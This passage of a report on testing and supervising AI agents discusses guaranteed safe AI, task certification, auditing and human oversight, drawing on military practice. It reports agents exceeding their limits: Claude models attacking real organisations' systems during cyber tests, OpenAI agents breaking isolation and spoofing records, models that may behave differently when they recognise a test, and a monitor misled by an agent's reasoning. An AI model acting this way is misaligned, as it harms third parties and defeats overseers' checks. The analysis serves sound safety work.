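Dalrymple and colleagues propose a much more ambitious version of the same approach, called guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may be absolute, or it may cap the probability of harm. For the shop, the world model would have to cover the database, the bills and the people who read the agent's emails.

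Each part can be more or less rigorous. A world model might be a trained simulator that nobody can interpret, a set of cause-and-effect models that human experts have audited, or a model formally derived from the laws of physics. The specification might cover one narrow property or everything people care about. The verifier might use anything from informal tests to a proof short enough for a person to read.

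The guarantee can be no stronger than the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, an agent that provably meets the specification in the model will meet it in reality over n steps with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With an error rate of one in 1,000 and a task of 1,000 steps, this guarantees only a 37% chance of safety. Guaranteeing 99% would require an error rate of about one in 100,000. The true chance may be much higher, since many errors in the model would do no harm, but the proof wouldn't show that.

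Progress since 2024 has mostly been in the verifier, because AI can now write many proofs that used to need experts. Soteria is in effect a small working example of the whole proposal, with tool contracts as the world model and the formulas as the specification. Work on larger world models is at an earlier stage. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn models that a program can formally analyse, and cites methods that measure how far such a model differs from its environment. Zheng and colleagues want perception software to report "unknown" when its assumptions fail, so a planner doesn't treat a guess as a fact.

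The main objection is that better proofs leave most of the problem unsolved, because the world model and the specification were always the hard parts. In the review *Towards Safe World Models*, Yu (2026) concludes that accurate predictions alone do not make a world model safe, because errors in its memory, in its evaluation of plans or in later updates can still lead to unsafe decisions. A specification can also be valid but wrong. Dantas and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4o translated planning problems from English into a formal language. It produced valid statements 96.1% of the time, but only 24.8% had the right meaning. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and current models probably do better, but a verifier would not catch any errors that remain in the specification.

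Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that both parts are difficult and offer three replies to the claim that the world is too complex to model:

- A world model can include its own uncertainty, and the guarantee will be weaker where the model is less reliable.
- An AI that could carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would need an accurate picture of the world, so accurate models must be possible.
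- Every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit.

The third reply is right, and it is a good reason to write a world model even when no proof is possible. The second is weaker, because an AI might predict the world accurately using billions of weights that nobody can read, and engineers could not audit such a model. The first is sound, but in some areas the guarantee may become too weak to be useful.

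The shop's emails are one such area. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people by listing everything they might do and requiring the proof to hold in every case. A customer might misread any message, forward it to a competitor or act on it foolishly, so hardly any email would pass. If the modellers leave out unlikely reactions, more emails pass, but the proof then depends on their judgement of what customers are likely to do.

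## Testing, approving and supervising general AI agents

Guards and proofs leave much of an agent's work uncovered, such as the content of the online shop's emails. For that work, the shop relies on testing the agent, choosing which jobs to give it, and having people who can step in when it goes wrong. Armed forces have long-established practices for all three, and by the end of 2026 AI developers had partly adopted some of them.

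### Approval for particular tasks

The Department of Defense recommends task-based certification for autonomous systems. Testers approve a machine for particular tasks in particular conditions and add more as evidence accumulates, much as an air force qualifies a pilot for daylight flying before night landings. They break a mission into smaller tasks, build realistic scenarios for each one, and score the results on measures such as accuracy, time and safety. They withhold approval for any task in which the machine has not proved trustworthy. If human operators must already meet a standard for the same task, testers can use that standard as a benchmark.

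The online shop could approve its agent this way, first for questions about deliveries, then for refunds under $50, and much later for changes to the database. If the agent correctly handled all of several hundred past cases of one of the simpler tasks, the shop could put an upper bound of about 1% on the agent's failure rate for that task.

AI developers mostly assess the model rather than the task, because they sell a general agent as able to do any task a customer gives it. The *Risk Report* published in August 2026 by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is probably the closest equivalent to a military approval document. Its part on misaligned models (models that act against their developers' intentions) is structured much like an assurance case, with eight main claims, supporting claims for two of them, and a list of limitations. It separates use inside the company from use by customers,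 and reversible harms from irreversible ones. But its claims mostly concern catastrophic harm, so they could all be true of an agent that regularly made ordinary errors, such as refunding the wrong customers.

Approving tasks one at a time seems to defeat the purpose of a general agent, and it is practical only if somebody also removes the tools that each task doesn't need. An agent with 40 tools can make 40⁵, or about 100 million, different sequences of five calls, even before counting the different text each call might contain. An agent with six tools can make 7,776. The shop can remove tools because it decides which credentials the agent gets, whereas the developer doesn't know what its customers will connect.

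Two safe tasks may also be unsafe together. Looking up customers' addresses and answering emails from strangers are each harmless alone, but an agent that does both could send a customer's address to a stranger. Testers would have to approve the combination separately. The Department of Defense concedes that task-based certification requires considerable resources and some subjective judgement. It still suits a company that deploys an agent for a few well-defined jobs, but it suits the developer of a general model much less.

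### Retesting after a change

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires testers to keep pace with a changing AI model. They can do this through regression testing, which means rerunning old tests after each change to see whether anything that used to work has stopped working.

Agents should be easy to retest because many copies can run at once. A hundred copies can finish 3,000 ten-minute tasks in five hours, while one copy would need 500. But an agent changes more often than most weapons do, and in more places. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, published summaries of its tests of three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos in June, September and November 2026. The shop may edit its instructions to the agent every week, and the supplier of a tool may change how the tool behaves without telling anyone.

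Frequent releases make it harder to ensure that test evidence describes the released model. The November summary by METR (2026) contains observations from 23 September, nearly seven weeks before the summary appeared in the model's system card (the developer's report on its tests of a model). The observations concern a snapshot that METR elsewhere calls "Model 3 Early". If Anthropic trained the model further after that snapshot, they describe a predecessor of the model that customers received.

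A developer may also detect a regression in retesting and not act on it. Anthropic trained two versions of Claude Mythos 5. Training for the first included tasks meant to teach proper limits, such as impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. Training for the second left these tasks out. The second version did slightly worse on tests of alignment, which measure whether a model acts as its developers intend, but the difference was no larger than the usual variation between training runs. Employees found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic chose it.

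Anthropic now considers that choice a mistake. In a later experiment, it gave a half-trained version of the model a wider range of such tasks. The resulting model averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where 1 is best, compared with about 4.1 for the version of Mythos 5 that Anthropic had chosen.

The original decision was an easy mistake to make, because small regressions are hard to distinguish from chance. If a change doubles an agent's failure rate from 1% to 2%, testers need about 2,300 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Even then, they would know only that these two models differ. To show that the change in training caused the difference, they would have to train several models with the change and several without it, as Hamilton and colleagues did with ten random seeds per configuration. That is practical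 for a small docking agent but hardly for one of the largest models.

The shop's problem is simpler because it only needs to know whether its own agent still works. It can treat the model version, instructions and tools as one configuration, keep it fixed where the suppliers allow, and rerun its tests when any part changes.

### Outside testers and secret tests

The Pentagon's independent test data are useful because developers never see them. AI developers, by contrast, run most of their own tests and decide which results to publish. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks but could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities from them. For the next version, METR (2026) had ten business days of access and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. It ran a few tests of its own, but its work was closer to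 a review of the developer's evidence than to an independent test.

The terms of such reviews also matter. Any company participating in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) could withdraw partway through and remove non-public information about itself. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

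In October, Anthropic began to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave up its veto under this arrangement. The company can remove information only in narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it considers a removal justified. These terms are much better than the earlier ones, though other developers may not offer them.

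SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have each agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that the pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. A company could meet the December deadline just by signing a contract, and its auditor might start a month before the company has minimum standards to audit.

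Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that auditing is premature. Companies do not make standardised safety claims that an auditor could verify, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training only taught the models to do well on them. This is a good argument against having auditors certify that a model is safe, but a weaker one against having them check facts that can be established without new science, such as whether the company ran the tests it reported and whether it tested the version it released.

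An auditor also needs to be independent of the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators need expertise and independence, and should not hold shares in the company or depend on it for money. Yet Anthropic pays Accenture, a consulting firm, to evaluate it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. METR did its pre-release tests unpaid. Even after its staff cuts, DOT&E gets its money from the government and reports to Congress. The December commitments apparently give the auditors no power to stop a release.

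Tests of AI models are also harder to keep secret. A military tester can take a vehicle to a government range, but a tester who uses a model over the internet sends every question to the developer's computers. A contract can forbid the developer to train on the questions, but the tester must trust the developer to comply.

*Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that companies give their private tests to third parties, who would run them and publish the results but not the questions. Its precedent is Euro NCAP, which has rated new cars in crash tests since 1997. Carmakers take part voluntarily because good ratings are valuable to them. They know the tests in advance, but this does little harm because a car built to protect its passengers in a published crash test will usually protect them in similar crashes. Secrecy matters more for models, because a model trained on published questions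 may have learned only the answers.

### When tests reached real systems

Because a missile may fail during a test, range staff clear people from the area and normally give a safety officer a way to destroy the missile if it leaves its course. In several tests of AI agents in 2026, the equivalent protection was missing or did not work.

In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. All four happened during cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. Each test gave the model a fictional scenario and the task of retrieving a hidden piece of data from a target machine. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in the test environment had left a connection open. The incidents involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active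 work.

The designers wrongly believed that the environment was sealed. That belief made it reasonable to run the models without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on released models, as is standard in such tests. None of the instructions named the systems that the model was allowed to attack, which would hardly matter if it could reach no others. Isolation was therefore the only barrier, and one configuration error removed it. A better test range would check from the inside that it is sealed, before and during every run, and its instructions would still state the limits of the exercise.

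Anthropic then reran the models from various points in the records, with changes to the evidence in front of them. The models differed considerably:

- Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.
- An internal research model had stopped when it realised that the systems were real. In most reruns it continued.
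- Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence to the contrary. Clearer evidence made little difference to its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

A plain statement of scope would therefore probably have helped with one model, but depending on it for all three would be a mistake. Telling the models that everything was simulated also made the tests less informative. If a model attacks a system that its developers have said is not real, they can't easily tell whether the model was obedient, mistaken or reckless.

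Nobody stopped the attacks while they were happening. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 records, and disclosed them in July. In August it found the fourth, which dated from January, among records the first search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

Anthropic also tested whether two of its monitors would have caught the three incidents it studied in depth. One is a filter in its coding product that blocks dangerous actions before they run, and the other reads records afterwards.

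| Model | Actions the filter would have blocked | What the later review would have flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 66% | About 1% of actions |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | About 50% of actions during the attack |
| Internal research model | 7% | The incident, but probably only because the model itself remarked on the harm |

The later review failed on Mythos 5 because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated, an example of a guard sharing the agent's error. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, leaving only the instructions, the commands and their results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. Anthropic reports that newer monitors, which stop a test while it is running, catch these behaviours reliably.

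The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes the four incidents as a problem in the supply chain for tests, since one partner built all the tests involved. Other incidents had other causes. In a similar exercise, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, as was then standard in its cyber tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer gives models internet access in such tests. In October, Gold's *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (2026) cited a State Department spokesman as saying that an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications.

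At OpenAI, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated at OpenAI for six days, and noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 7% of the records METR examined were spoofed. Testers therefore need to keep their records where the agents can't write to them.

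Tests on a completely sealed range may not show how agents behave on the open internet, where many of them will work. Military testers handle a similar problem by alternating between simulation and live trials. Agent testers could do the same, using copies of websites for most tests and running the live ones with account holders and organisations that have agreed to take part.

### Systems that may recognise a test

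An aircraft flies the same way whether or not anyone is scoring the flight. The best-known exception among machines is probably Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a language model might acquire similar behaviour without anyone intending it, because its training includes a great deal of text about AI tests and many tasks in artificial environments.

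METR (2026) uses the term evaluation awareness for a system's detection that it is being evaluated. This awareness makes test results misleading only if the system behaves better when it notices a test. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 5% of real tasks, but recognises 90% of tests and follows every rule in those. Testers would then see failures in only 0.5% of runs on average, and would have a 22% chance of seeing none in 300 runs. A result of no failures would suggest that the failure rate is at most 1%. Running more tests of the same kind would estimate the 0.5% rate more precisely but would not reveal the 5% rate in real tasks.

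The system cards of 2026 treat this as a practical problem. The February card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes preliminary tests by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. An early version of the model remarked so often that it was being tested that Apollo thought it could learn little about the model's alignment without much more work. Anthropic's August risk report lists as a limitation of its argument that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. A model's written reasoning is also an incomplete measure of this awareness, because models do not write down everything that influences their answers.

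In the cybersecurity incidents, models made the opposite mistake and treated the real world as a test. Anthropic suggests that its models may lean towards this conclusion when they are uncertain, because many of their training environments are simulations. Test results are a poor guide to real use both for a model that behaves well only in tests, which looks safer than it is, and for one that behaves recklessly whenever it suspects a test, which may look more dangerous than it is.

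Anthropic met this difficulty when it recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. The comparison is reasonable evidence of improvement, but it remains uncertain whether either newer model would act harmfully in a real system.

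Developers have two main responses. One is to make tests more realistic, for example by starting from records of real work instead of an invented scenario, as Anthropic did when it reran the incidents. As a useful check, Anthropic also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual results from the incident without the preceding conversation, and these copies were much more likely to read the results as coming from a real system. Realism has limits, though, because a more capable model may notice smaller flaws in a simulation, and a perfectly realistic test would have to be capable of real harm.

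The other response is to keep monitoring the model after release, when most of its tasks are real. METR relied on this in March 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage its users' work. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but considered several supporting claims weak. It said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

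Public use is strong evidence about common failures but weaker evidence about rare ones, and it depends on somebody looking for failures. One of the four incidents that Anthropic later disclosed involved an early version of Opus 4.6. It happened in January, two months before METR's review, and nobody knew about it until August. It occurred in a test, not in public use, so METR's statement was still correct. But the delay shows how long a serious incident can go unnoticed, even at a company that records everything its models do in tests.

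### A person as the fallback

When tests leave doubt about an agent, a common answer is to have a person supervise it. That person may be on the loop, like the supervisors of the F-16 tests at Eglin, or in the loop. The Department of Defense uses "in the loop" to mean that the person is an integral part of the system, like someone who must decide on each of its recommendations.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, people were in a position to stop the Patriot air defence system from firing, but they did not prevent two fatal friendly-fire incidents. On 22 March, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

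In the first case, the Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, and the system that should have identified the aircraft as friendly was not working. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The British board of inquiry found that the criteria for classifying such missiles were too broad, and that Patriot crews were trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

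The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, examined Patriot's performance in the war and reached a similar conclusion in 2005. It found that the system was largely automatic and operators were trained to trust its software. This suited the heavy missile attacks Patriot was designed for, but in Iraq coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and Patriot engaged only nine enemy missiles. The roughly 60 batteries in the field could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare error was likely to kill someone. The board recommended more operator involvement, with new software, displays and training to support it.

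The operators had the authority to intervene but lacked the time and the independent information to use it well. Most of the information they could check the computer's label against came from the same system. A person who approves an agent's commands may be in a similar position if the agent also writes the explanation of each command. Anthropic's experience with its monitor suggests the supervisor should see the command and its likely effects before the agent's reasons for it, or perhaps instead of them.

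Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approved about 93% of the agent's requests for permission. This does not prove that they were careless, since most requests are harmless. Suppose the shop's agent asks for approval 200 times a day and one request in 1,000 would do damage. A supervisor who approved everything would be right 99.9% of the time but would let through one damaging command every five days on average. The important measure is the share of damaging requests that people refuse, which is almost impossible to infer from the overall approval rate.

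Experience appears to change how people supervise agents. In another Anthropic study from 2026, new users of Claude Code let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They may have moved from approving each step to watching the whole job. This could be better supervision if they notice problems early, but it could be worse because an agent can send an email or delete a table before anyone interrupts. The figures do not show which effect is larger.

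Automatic filters can reduce the number of requests that people have to judge. The filter in Claude Code refers a decision to the user after refusing three actions in a row. Anthropic considers it unlikely that a model could have carried out the attacks in its cybersecurity tests under this rule without the user knowing. That is plausible for Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7, but less plausible for the internal research model, because the filter would have refused only 7% of its actions.

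The safety pilots on the X-62A had a much easier job than most supervisors of agents, although the aircraft was fast. Each pilot was trained to fly it, watched one agent at a time, knew what the test should involve, and had controls that worked independently of the agent. Once the agent was disconnected, the pilot could fly the aircraft home. An employee at the online shop may be supervising several agents between other duties and may not understand a database command. If an agent stops halfway through a migration, the employee has no similarly simple way to recover.

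Military testers treat the operator as part of the system under test. The Department of Defense's manual calls for measuring operators' workload and quantitatively assessing how they think and respond physically. A company could test its own supervisors by occasionally mixing staged requests, which look harmful but can't do any damage, with the agent's real ones. If the supervisors refused 60 out of 60 staged requests, the upper bound on the share of harmful requests they miss would be about 5%, provided the staged requests resembled real ones and arrived at the end of a long shift as well as at the beginning.
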